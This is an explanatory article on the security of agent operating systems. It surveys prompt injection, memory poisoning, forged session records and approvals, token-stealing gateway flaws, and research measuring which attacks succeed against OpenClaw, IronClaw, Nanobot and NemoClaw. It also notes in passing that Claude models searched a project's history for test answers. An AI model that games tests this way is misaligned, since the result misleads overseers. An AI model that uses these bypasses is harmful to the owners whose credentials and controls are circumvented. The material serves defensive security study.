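# Security architecture of agent operating systems with web services, shell access and subagents

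## What is an agent operating system?

An agent operating system is a long-running program that lets language models act on a computer. It feeds text to a model, carries out the actions the model requests, keeps files and memories between sessions, starts other agents, and takes messages and commands from outside, usually over HTTP, the web's request-and-reply protocol. The best-known example, OpenClaw, appeared in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and over 100 published vulnerabilities.

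An agent, as the programmer Simon Willison defines it, is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The harness is the program around the model that builds its input and carries out its requests. A harness becomes an agent operating system when it runs continuously and manages agents, tools, stored state and communication together. The name comes from operating systems such as Linux and Windows, which share a machine's processor, memory and files among programs and stop those programs from interfering with one another.

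### One request through the loop

The harness spends most of its time waiting for a chat message, a call from another web service, or a timer. Messages and calls arrive at the gateway, the service that receives outside traffic and controls who may talk to the agent. For example, it may keep a list of allowed accounts or require a pairing step before it accepts anything from a new account.

Pirch and colleagues follow a message that asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness looks up the conversation to which the message belongs and assembles a block of text called the system prompt:

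*p* = *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*)

Here *I* is the agent's identity (its name, manner and standing instructions), *M* the memories relevant to the event, such as the town where the user lives, *T* the descriptions of the available tools, *S* the descriptions of the installed skills, and *C* the conversation so far. A tool is a program with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that searches the web or writes a file. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. The system prompt and then the user's message begin a message list.

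The harness sends this list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the list to the model again. In the weather example, one pass would fetch the forecast and a later pass would use it to write the spreadsheet. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or the number of passes reaches a limit. The harness then picks out the messages meant for the user, and the gateway delivers them. The rest of the list, which the user never sees, can hold private data.

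The model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions on the file and the network, so ordinary code can refuse an action before it happens. The model's input is the weak point, because whatever the weather service returned is now in the same list as the user's request, and the next tool call depends on the whole list. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow someone other than its user, and a sentence hidden in a forecast is enough to attempt it. An instruction to ignore such sentences is only more text in the list, which later text can override.

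An injected sentence can persist across sessions. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so the harness periodically condenses old material into stored notes, and the sentence can survive in them. Reading a skill before installing it also cannot show for certain what it will do. The model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or conversation.

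### The parts in a real product

OpenFang is an open-source program first released publicly in February 2026. Its introductory page, *The Agent Operating System*, describes it as a full operating system for autonomous agents and explicitly not as a framework. However, heise's *AI Automation in Rust*, a report on version 0.6.0, calls it a framework that focuses on running and coordinating agents. The table lists the parts named in OpenFang's architecture guide next to the operating-system roles that Pirch and colleagues assign to such parts.

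| Part | What it does | In OpenFang | Counterpart in an ordinary operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives events and sends replies | HTTP server with over 140 endpoints; adapters for 40 messaging platforms | Network interface |
| Harness core | Runs the loop and enforces permissions | A "kernel" for permissions, schedules and budgets; a separate "runtime" for the loop | Kernel |
| Tools | Carry out single actions | 53 built in, including a shell | System calls |
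| Skills | Describe how to do a task | 60 bundled | Programs |
| Model's input | Holds the current message list | Conversation history and recalled memories | Working memory |
| Stored state | Outlives the session | A database of memories, sessions and facts | Disk |
| Scheduler | Starts work without a user | Timed messages to agents | Scheduler |
| Model | Chooses the next action | Usually a remote service | User |

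A message from Telegram enters through the HTTP server and passes over a bridge to the kernel, then to the runtime, which runs the loop. According to OpenFang's guide to agents, the loop runs at most 50 times per message, and any tool that runs longer than 120 seconds is stopped. Before each tool call, the kernel checks whether the agent's manifest, the file that describes the agent, grants that kind of action, such as running shell commands or starting another agent. OpenFang's stated rule is that a subagent, an agent started by another agent, receives some of its parent's permissions and no others.

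A program that can reach OpenFang's HTTP server can send messages through it, start an agent, choose the agent's model, or change schedules and skill settings. The control plane is the set of interfaces that change settings, permissions and credentials. In OpenFang, the same server handles both the control plane and ordinary tasks.

### Two senses of the term

OpenFang is an operating system *for* agents. It manages them as a conventional operating system manages applications. The research system AIOS is another example. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIOS as an agent runtime with a scheduler, a memory manager, and a context manager that handles the models' input.

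Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, is already an operating system, whatever its makers call it. To count as one, an agent must meet three conditions. It shares the machine's processes, files and connections among several activities, such as a main task, its subagents and background jobs. It controls the only interface through which programs reach those resources, the tool call. And it keeps state that shapes later sessions. A chatbot meets none of these conditions, and a simple tool-using agent with no memory meets only the second. Li and colleagues found the functions they looked for, at least in part, in all five widely used agents they examined.

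The wider sense is more useful for security because it covers programs that users installed without thinking of them as operating systems. It also raises the question of which part of an operating system the model corresponds to, and the literature disagrees. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2023 that language models are "the kernel process of a new Operating System", and AIOS adopts that view. Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor, while Pirch and colleagues treat it as an untrusted user. Lin and colleagues would resolve the disagreement by dividing the system into a part that computes with probabilities, which includes the model, and a part that controls by fixed rules.

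Every other part of a computer has to trust the kernel, so a designer who treats the model as the kernel has nothing left to check it with. Pirch and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output, and they require the harness to stay secure even then. This assumption is pessimistic for a model that resists most attacks, but a design that meets the requirement does not need revising each time someone finds a new way to mislead the model.

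### Authority and the confused deputy

A program's authority is everything it can do, directly or by asking another program. For example, OpenFang ships with an orchestrator agent that divides a task and hands the pieces to specialists. According to the tool lists in OpenFang's *Creating agents*, the orchestrator has no shell, but it can send messages to other agents, and the coder agent that also ships with OpenFang does have a shell. Anyone who judges the orchestrator only by its own tools will therefore underestimate its authority. The rule that a child gets no more than its parent doesn't block this indirect access when the coder is not the orchestrator's child.

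Least privilege is the principle that each program should have only the authority its task needs. In an example from Pirch and colleagues, a weather skill does not need access to private email, and a spreadsheet skill does not need an unrestricted shell. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and should therefore be checked. Pirch and colleagues draw three such boundaries: between the outside world and the agent, between what the model can reach directly and the core of the harness, and between that core and the host machine's files. They observe that in many current agents, the model's output, tools, memory and file access all operate inside a single zone of trust, so the inner boundaries are not enforced.

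*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows what can go wrong without such lines. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

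Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and its user, and had no means of stating which of them it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, and it soon turned out that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, had defined a capability in 1975 as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named in it. With tickets, the user hands the compiler a right to one output file instead of a file's name, and a user who holds no ticket for the billing file cannot cause anything to be written there. (OpenFang also speaks of capabilities, but means entries in a manifest. They state what kinds of action an agent may take and are silent about whose wish the agent is carrying out.)

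An agent is also a deputy, and it is easier to confuse than the compiler, which accepted only a single file name from a stranger. An agent acts with its owner's passwords and keys while reading whole pages written by strangers, and any sentence in those pages may work as an instruction.

A reference monitor ought to catch this. It is a check that every access passes through, that the programs under it cannot alter, and that is small enough for people to verify. Li and colleagues trace these criteria to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. Anderson complained that computer designers of his day had assumed a harmless environment, in which violations happen only by accident, and he saw little chance of making such a system secure afterwards. Li and colleagues find the same assumption in today's agents, whose harnesses are designed as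 if the model will cooperate, and they count 65 of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms as missing. Some engineers therefore leave the agent as it is and restrict it from outside. Nvidia's NemoClaw, for instance, runs an existing agent inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach.

### Sources of harm and blast radius

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) groups the dangers of agents by source. A user may direct the agent to do damage, out of malice or because they do not understand a command. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Or an outsider may attack, through prompt injection or an ordinary flaw in the surrounding software. The model can misbehave without ill will. For example, Claude models have searched a code project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic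 expects more capable models to make fewer simple mistakes but to be better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid. The categories can overlap, as when an attacker emails an employee a prompt to paste in and the hostile text reaches the agent from the person it is supposed to obey.

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The upper limit of that damage is the blast radius: everything that an attacker or a faulty agent can read, change or destroy once a given component is compromised. In the simplest form,

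risk = chance of failure × damage if it fails

Suppose one agent fails in 1 task out of 1,000 and can ruin an hour's work, while another fails in 1 out of 10,000 but can reach a database that would take 1,000 hours to rebuild. The expected loss per task is 0.001 hours for the first agent and 0.1 hours for the second, so the second is 100 times as risky even though it fails a tenth as often.

The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It treats its factors as independent, but a valuable target draws more attacks. It also gives an average, which understates the risk to an owner who could not recover from a single bad loss. Both are further reasons to limit the damage.

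According to Anthropic, training and safeguards have lowered the chance that an agent fails, while the damage it could do, its blast radius, has grown with the access people grant it. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. In April 2026 it held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high. Limiting what an agent can reach also guards against harm from any source, whether the user, the model or an intruder. For example, nobody can steal a password from the sandbox if it never enters it.

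### Why web access, a shell and subagents compound

An HTTP interface mainly raises the chance of failure, since any program that can reach it could send it commands, while a shell mainly raises the damage a failure can do. A calendar tool can only act on a calendar, but a shell command can do anything the user's account allows. OpenFang's guide warns against granting every shell command and recommends a list of permitted patterns. However, one pattern it presents as a good example allows any command starting with `python`, which would let an agent run any Python program.

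Subagents affect both factors. Each runs its own loop and reads its own input, which gives an attacker another place to try an injection, and each holds some of the authority of the agent that started it. A subagent's report then enters its parent's message list, where the parent may trust it more than it would trust a web page.

A flaw in Ruflo, an open-source program that coordinates groups of up to 100 agents, involved a web service, shell access and subagents together. Ruflo sends its agents' actions through one service, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect outside tools and data to an agent. NIST's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) reports that the default installation left this service open to the network without authentication. The service offered 233 tools, including a shell and tools for managing agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw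 Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, which describes the security firm Noma's work. An intruder could run commands, read the keys to the owner's model accounts, start agents at the owner's expense and plant false lessons in the store the agents learn from. The intruder's requests went directly to the tools, so the attack didn't require a model to make a mistake. Ruflo's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.16.3. A password requirement would have kept the shell from anyone without one. If the service had offered no shell, an intruder could still have started agents on the owner's account, but would have lacked the shortest way to the keys.

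## Which operating-system protections do agents lack?

Agents now have most of the functions of an operating system but few of its protections. In October 2026 Li and colleagues took a list of mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. In May 2026 Pirch and colleagues reported which attacks worked against four agents. Both studies found that existing defences mostly protect the host machine from the agent, and that little protects the users, skills and tools inside one agent from one another.

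### The map of 116 mechanisms

The textbook list contains 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, scheduling, identity and packaging. Li and colleagues used textbooks rather than known attacks so that they could also include protections that agent researchers had never named. For each mechanism, they searched research published since 2022 and the documentation of five agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT), as well as any open source code. They then gave the mechanism one of five verdicts.

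| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Present with essentially the same meaning, so known defences carry over | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | A path check in the file tool that a shell command never meets | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for a single task | 65 |
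| Mutated | Present, but it works differently enough that the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state | 14 |
| Novel | No equivalent in an operating system | Tokens, the units of text that models process, which are a computing resource and also cost money | 9 |

The first four counts add up to 116. "Novel" is a second label on nine mechanisms that already carry another verdict.

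Anderson's three tests for a reference monitor separate the isomorphic mechanisms from the degraded ones. A rule in the system prompt fails all three because the model may ignore it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify its effect in advance. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the owner sees a protection and relies on it.

The missing mechanisms cluster in a few subsystems. Agents lack 9 of the 12 mechanisms for files, 6 of the 8 for persistent state, 5 of the 6 for networking and all 6 for resource accounting. For example, they have no quota on disk space or tokens, no way to undo a half-finished series of changes as one unit, and no signatures showing who published a skill. Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven are ordinary functions and four are protections: separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes,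 and hooks, which let outside code intercept a tool call. All four protections work at the border between the agent and its host, so putting an agent in a sandbox doesn't change the findings about the mechanisms inside it.

The figure of 65 is easy to overinterpret because it gives every mechanism the same weight. The absence of a debugger counts as much as the absence of privilege levels. The host can also make up for some of the gaps. Linux, for instance, can cap the memory of the container in which an agent runs, although the cap applies to the whole agent, not to individual tasks within it. "Missing" means only that Li and colleagues found no counterpart in the material they searched.

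The evidence behind the verdicts is uneven. Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms themselves and relied on a published measurement, attack or product document for 10, including three they also tested. The remaining 84 verdicts, 72% of the map, rest on their own analysis of how the agents work, specifically where enforcement happens. A single piece of harness code that blocks an action regardless of the model's output would overturn a "degraded" verdict. The map also leaves out the model itself. Li and colleagues use its known weaknesses only to explain why the rest of the system cannot trust its output.

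### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

Li and colleagues checked the map with thirteen experiments on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They picked mechanisms they could test safely and prioritized those that documentation could not settle. They examined where each agent enforces a boundary, who writes the state the agent later relies on, and what tasks and subagents inherit.

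Every run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, which had no route to the internet. All three harnesses used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so differences between products most likely came from the harness, including its prompts and tools. A relay kept the model account's key outside the container. Each run had up to three stages, in which the agent wrote a file, resumed the session and read the file back. The experimenters tested each product's permission modes separately, from the default to one that bypasses approval.

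In a scripted run, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's choices. In a real-model run, the model chose its own actions, which showed whether the risky action happened in practice. The experimenters repeated each real-model test five times. In one experiment, the script acted as the agent and the model acted as the reviewer that approves or blocks the agent's actions.

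They judged results from the container's files and processes because tools can misreport. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. They also counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it. Their first forged session record had the wrong format, and all three products ignored it, which made them look protected against forged records. Once they corrected the format, all three products loaded the record as a message from the user.

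Of the 25 tested verdicts, 16 matched the analysis, 7 became more precise and 2 changed. The two that changed concerned the identity of a running task and the authentication of a message's sender. Both had been rated "missing" because documentation suggested that agents had neither. The tests found no working protection in either case, but they showed that every product attaches some handle or label, so both verdicts moved to "degraded". The handle can point to a wrapper around the process, and the label is only text.

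An operating system keeps a clock that programs can read but not set, whereas an agent receives the date as text. Li and colleagues therefore expected that any text could mislead an agent about the date, but tests showed a narrower weakness. A forged date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system's date. A forged time returned by a tool misled them in all 15 runs, while they acted correctly in 15 control runs with the true time. An agent without a shell would have had no second source for the date.

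In another experiment, researchers changed a file after the agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. In scripted runs, only Claude Code's own write tool refused to overwrite the newer version. With the real model, the change survived in all 99 valid runs because the model reread the file or added to its end. The model's behavior made up for the harness's missing check, but a different model, or one influenced by injected text, might overwrite the change.

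The failures often involved a check that covered one route and left another open. The shell could write to places where a file tool had refused to write, and could reach network addresses that the built-in fetch tools blocked. Subagents inherited all of their parents' permissions, and automatic reviewers read text supplied by the agents they judged. Two of the three products could rewrite their own transcripts.

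Five repeats can't establish how often something happens. Even when an action occurs in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends down to 57%. The results also cover only one model, three products and non-interactive use, and a new version could change any of these results. Li and colleagues estimate that "missing" would remain the verdict on at least half of the map even if testing overturned the other 84 verdicts at the same rate as the tested ones. The tested mechanisms weren't chosen at random, so this estimate is only a rough guide. A stricter count using only the 13 tested mechanisms that began as "missing" gives about the same figure.

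### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Knowing which protections an agent lacks doesn't tell its owner which attacks will work. Pirch and colleagues chose four agents with different design aims, each the most popular of its kind on GitHub. OpenClaw aims for broad functionality. IronClaw reimplements the same idea in Rust, a memory-safe language, with security as a main goal, and runs many of its tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines so that people can review it. NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network traffic.

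The assumed attacker knows the source code but has no access to the host. Eleven of the sixteen attacks come from someone already allowed to message the agent, and five come through a skill. The goals include reading another user's secret, overwriting the agent's memory, changing its program code, stealing credentials and deleting logs. The study leaves out attacks on the web management interface.

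Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the testers reset to a saved state before every test. The main experiment used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122b-a10b. The testers attached small monitoring programs to the Linux kernel using eBPF to report events such as file writes and network connections as they occurred, so they did not have to rely on the agent's account. The monitor also had to follow child processes and containers, because when an agent asks the container service Docker to run something, the work happens in a process that is not a descendant of the agent's own.

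The table groups results by the protection each attack tested. The totals leave out attacks that did not apply, usually because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and added code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
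| Sandboxing of the agent's files and the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Successful attacks in all | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw's outer sandbox stopped attackers from changing the agent's code or configuration, reading secrets from its environment and collecting credentials from the user's home folder. Its network filter also blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses. But all five attacks on separation succeeded. One user could read and alter what another had told the agent, and one skill could read another skill's private file. The sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so it does not separate users or skills from each other.

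All four systems let an attacker read another user's data and make the agent write to an outsider. IronClaw's total of successful attacks was low partly because it has fewer features, so four attacks did not apply to it. Of the attacks that did apply, a larger share succeeded against IronClaw than against Nanobot. Nanobot blocked every attack in the sandboxing group, but the testers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default.

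Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's poor result partly to the lack of sandboxing by default. But the guide *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) says that since versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, OpenClaw has automatically sandboxed execution that the user has not configured, provided that the machine has a suitable runtime environment. The study tested a later version, 2026.4.15, so its test machine may have lacked such an environment. The result is best read as describing OpenClaw without a working sandbox.

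The study shows which attacks can work but doesn't measure how often they succeed. Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts reached the goal, so an attack that works 30% of the time would have about a 66% chance of being counted (1 − 0.7³). They also used recommended default settings wherever possible, and a careful owner could choose stricter ones. For example, an owner who lets nobody else message the agent would be less exposed to the eleven attacks that begin with a message. Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be secure without expert configuration, which is a fair standard for software with hundreds of thousands of followers.

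### How much depends on the model

The choice of model made a large difference for OpenClaw. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks, 16 succeeded with Qwen, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 with GPT-5.5. It made little difference for IronClaw, where seven attacks succeeded with each of the first three models and six with GPT-5.5. One of the seven with Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only after a change of wording.

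Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. This conclusion fits IronClaw better than OpenClaw, where the strongest model prevented 11 of the 16 attacks. A determined attacker would probably do better than these counts suggest, because the testers mostly reused the same prompts to save money, and a simple injection overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's one refusal on IronClaw. In the same test, GPT-5.5 retrieved the other user's secret and withheld only the readable text from its answer.

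In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 hostile tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a version of OpenClaw with added defences). They planted unique fake credentials in each workspace, then searched for them in nine output channels, including replies, memory and logs. Attack success rates ranged from 20% to 70% across 15 combinations of system and model.

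SeClaw cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features that attackers could use. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was already near 22% on every system, and the extra defences barely changed it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw did worse in two of the four groups of attacks. But malicious plugins succeeded every time on systems without hardening, whatever the model. Their code runs inside the gateway's own process without going through the model, so the model has no chance to refuse it, as it can with attacks that have to persuade it.

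### Where the analogy helps

Pirch and colleagues match each part of an agent to a part of an operating system, with the harness as the kernel and the model as an untrusted user. The comparison is useful when it suggests a remedy that engineers already know.

Process isolation is one of these protections. When a user chains programs in a Linux shell, each program has its own memory and passes on only its output. One program's permission to read a protected file does not extend to the next. An agent's tools, by contrast, all add their output to one message list. By analogy with the shell, each tool call should have its own context, containing only the data it needs, and defined channels for input and output. The harness could also give each user a separate session store and workspace. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation of this kind in any of the four agents.

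Several new attacks on agents resemble older attacks on operating systems. Li and colleagues describe memory poisoning, which plants false notes for the agent to find later, as tampering with a store that has no integrity protection. An attack that makes an agent waste tokens is a denial of service on a system without quotas. Both have established defences that engineers can adapt.

### Where the analogy breaks

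Treating the model as the user causes problems when several people share an agent. In an ordinary operating system, the kernel records which person each process is running for. An agent's single model acts for everyone who writes to it, often under one account on the host, so the host cannot distinguish one person's requests from another's. The harness has to track who made each request.

A deeper problem is that agents lack a reliable way to separate instructions from data. Modern processors can mark an area of memory as data, which prevents anything stored there from running as code. Prepared statements similarly keep database commands separate from the values users supply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, explains that these protections don't carry over to language models because a model processes trusted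 and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens. Developers can mark where the untrusted text begins or search it for instructions, but persistent attackers have repeatedly evaded both measures. The researchers conjecture, without proof, that the same will be true of every defence that relies on the model.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not determine which instructions an agent should follow. Agents are often supposed to adopt new instructions during a task, such as those in a skill or a tool's description. Web browsers have a comparable problem because pages load code from other sites, but a browser can usually identify the address that supplied a script and restrict what the script does. An agent often cannot determine where an instruction in its context came from, and it has only the model's training to restrict what that instruction can do.

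Permissions are also harder to write for an agent than for an app. An Android developer can list the permissions an app needs because the app has a fixed purpose. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task may change halfway through. A person or program must translate the task into precise rules, and a reference monitor will enforce those rules even if they are wrong. Checking that the rules match what the user meant remains an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

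Li and colleagues add five cases in which a standard defence relies on a property that agents lack. The agent writes its own audit log, trusts whatever it loads when it resumes a session, and has no trusted clock. It also receives error messages as text that can influence its next step, and the resource it consumes costs money. Designers have to restore the missing property before they can use the defence, for example by keeping the log where the agent cannot write to it.

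These objections don't undermine the comparison for the agent's actions. A harness can block a file overwrite regardless of why the model requested it, just as a kernel can block one requested by a program. The difficulty is with what the agent reads. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes dividing the work accordingly, with the ordinary kernel still controlling memory and devices and a second layer deciding who may speak for whom, which content may enter the model's context and how much trust a stored memory inherits. This layer could keep a stranger's web page out of the context of an agent that holds passwords. But if the task requires reading that page, the model will still process the stranger's words together with the owner's.

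## Why is a web service on your own machine a way in?

As the Ruflo flaw showed, an attacker who can send requests directly to an agent's web service does not need to mislead the model. Many agents run such a service even when one person uses them on one computer. A single long-running process holds the conversation, the running tasks and the credentials, and several other programs need to connect to it, such as a code editor, a browser dashboard, a phone app or perhaps another agent. All of them can already use HTTP. Many agents also accept WebSocket connections, which begin as an HTTP request and stay open so that either side can send data at any time. This suits an agent that reports its progress as it works.

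### What the loopback address proves

The address 127.0.0.1, usually called localhost, always refers to the computer itself. Connections to this loopback address never leave the machine, so a service that listens only there can't receive connections from other computers. A connection to the service therefore must have started on the same machine, but the owner didn't necessarily make it.

Any program on the machine can make that connection, including a software package the owner has just installed. So can a web page, because a browser runs code from every site its user visits, and that code can try to contact local addresses. In June 2025, researchers revealed that scripts from Meta and Yandex had used localhost this way to track millions of Android users across the web, according to FOSDEM's *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, the summary of a conference talk on Firefox's defences.

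A proxy can make distant callers look local too. Some owners run a reverse proxy, a server that accepts outside requests and forwards them, on the same machine as the agent. The agent then sees every forwarded request as coming from the loopback address. Cruz's study for the security-ratings company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, found that this setup was one of the two most common ways owners got around OpenClaw's restrictions on remote access, and warned that it can leave the agent open with no authentication. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* calls the assumption that local connections are safe "localhost trust".

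### What the browser checks

Browsers limit what one site can do to another by comparing origins. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port, so `http://localhost:3000` and `http://localhost:4000` are different origins. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin normally can't read another origin's responses, which prevents a site from reading its visitors' webmail.

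The same-origin policy mainly restricts reading. A page can still send some requests, such as form submissions, to another origin, and the server may act on them even though the page can't read the reply. An attack that relies on this is called cross-site request forgery. MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a site that changes the settings of a visitor's router.

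A server can relax the same-origin policy through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which uses response headers to specify which other origins may read the response. When a page tries to send a request that an ordinary form could not make, such as one with a JSON body, the browser first checks with the server that the page's origin may send it. A server that allows every origin removes both protections.

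Browsers let a page open a WebSocket to any origin and add an Origin header that identifies the page's site. The server has to check this header and refuse connections from unwanted sites. If its developers forget the check, the same-origin policy will not block those connections.

Even a strict CORS setting can fail against DNS rebinding. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into addresses, and an origin contains the name, not the address. In a rebinding attack, the attacker's domain first points to the attacker's server, which delivers a page, and later to 127.0.0.1, so the page's next request reaches the local service. Since the name has not changed, the browser treats the page and the service as one origin and lets the page read the response. The request still carries the attacker's domain in its Host header, so a service can defend itself by rejecting any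 request whose Host header is not one of its own names.

### Commands from callers nobody had checked

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, used to start an unauthenticated HTTP server automatically. Any local process could use the server to run shell commands with the user's privileges, and so could any website, because the server's CORS setting allowed requests from every origin (CVE Program, *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution*, 2026). The public CVE catalogue of software flaws lists this one as CVE-2026-22812, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Version 1.0.216 fixed it.

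The entry lists three weaknesses: missing authentication, a dangerous function that callers could reach, and a cross-origin policy that trusted unknown sites. Fixing only the cross-origin policy would have shut out most websites but left the server open to every other program on the machine. Authentication protects against both websites and local programs, as long as the attacker can't obtain the password.

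The person who reported the flaw emailed the developers on 17 November 2025 and received no reply, according to Endor Labs' *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution*. The public entry followed on 12 January 2026. The same person confirmed that the website attack worked in Firefox and noted that recent versions of Chrome might ask the user for permission first. An optional setting that helped other devices find the server also opened it to the whole local network.

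### A token sent to the wrong address

OpenClaw's gateway required a token, a secret string that the dashboard stored and sent when it connected. In CVE-2026-25253, the dashboard took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the token. An attacker could therefore craft a link that sent the token to their own server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that listening only on loopback did not prevent this, because the owner's own browser made the outgoing connection.

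OpenClaw's WebSocket server did not check the Origin header, so a page on any site could connect to the local gateway through the owner's browser and use a stolen token there, even if the attacker could not reach the gateway directly. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the security company combined this fault with the token theft. The token also let its holder change settings and approvals. An attacker could turn off the prompts that ask the owner before a dangerous command runs, and could move commands out of the sandbox onto the host, without needing a flaw in the sandbox itself.

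Version 2026.1.29 fixes the leak by requiring confirmation before the dashboard connects to a new gateway address. A token stolen another way could still do as much damage.

Other routes soon appeared. In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) reported that one of OpenClaw's tools accepted a gateway address with too few restrictions. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) described a setup procedure that found a gateway on the network and saved it without asking the owner to confirm it. In April, OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) reported that a discovered address stayed in the settings after the owner declined to trust it, and that credentials then went there. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a flaw that let the model supply the address, though only a loopback one, which gave prompt injection a possible path to the gateway's credentials.

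In each of these flaws, a different part of the program connected to an address that nobody had verified. A more general fix would tie each credential to the gateway that issued it and route every connection through one piece of code that blocks the credential from being sent anywhere else.

### An approval that the client could write

CVE-2026-28466 let clients that had already logged in bypass command approval. OpenClaw's gateway can pass commands to other connected computers, called nodes, and a command may need approval before it runs. The gateway marked approval in internal fields of the message it sent to the node, but it did not remove those fields from messages it received, so a client could fill them in itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) classifies the result as remote code execution.

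The node could not distinguish an approval granted by the gateway from one written by the client. The gateway was a confused deputy because it passed on the client's claim under its own authority. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 and warns that it could compromise developers' workstations and the machines that build and test their software. Version 2026.2.14 fixed it. The general remedy is to discard any approval that arrives from outside and look up the decision in a record only the gateway can write.

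### One credential for tasks and limits

In all three cases, whoever could give the agent a task could also escape the limits on that task. OpenCode didn't check credentials, so every caller had full access. In the first OpenClaw flaw, the token that let a dashboard send messages also let it reconfigure the sandbox. In the second, a client with ordinary gateway credentials could supply the approval meant to restrain it.

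OpenClaw's maintainers defend part of this arrangement. Under what GitLab's July advisory calls the "trusted-operator model", anyone who has authenticated to the gateway counts as trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as an approval or a sandbox, so an operator who changes the sandbox settings is using the product as intended. That is reasonable for a personal assistant with one owner, who needs some way to change the settings. It is harder to defend when a browser, a phone and an editor plug-in all hold the same token. None of them needs to switch off the sandbox for its everyday work, but a thief who compromises any one of them can do so.

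Products that manage groups of agents have the same problem. Ruflo's default installation was open, which repeated OpenCode's fault on a larger scale. In OpenFang, tasks and the control plane share a server, and only that server's checks on each request keep them separate.

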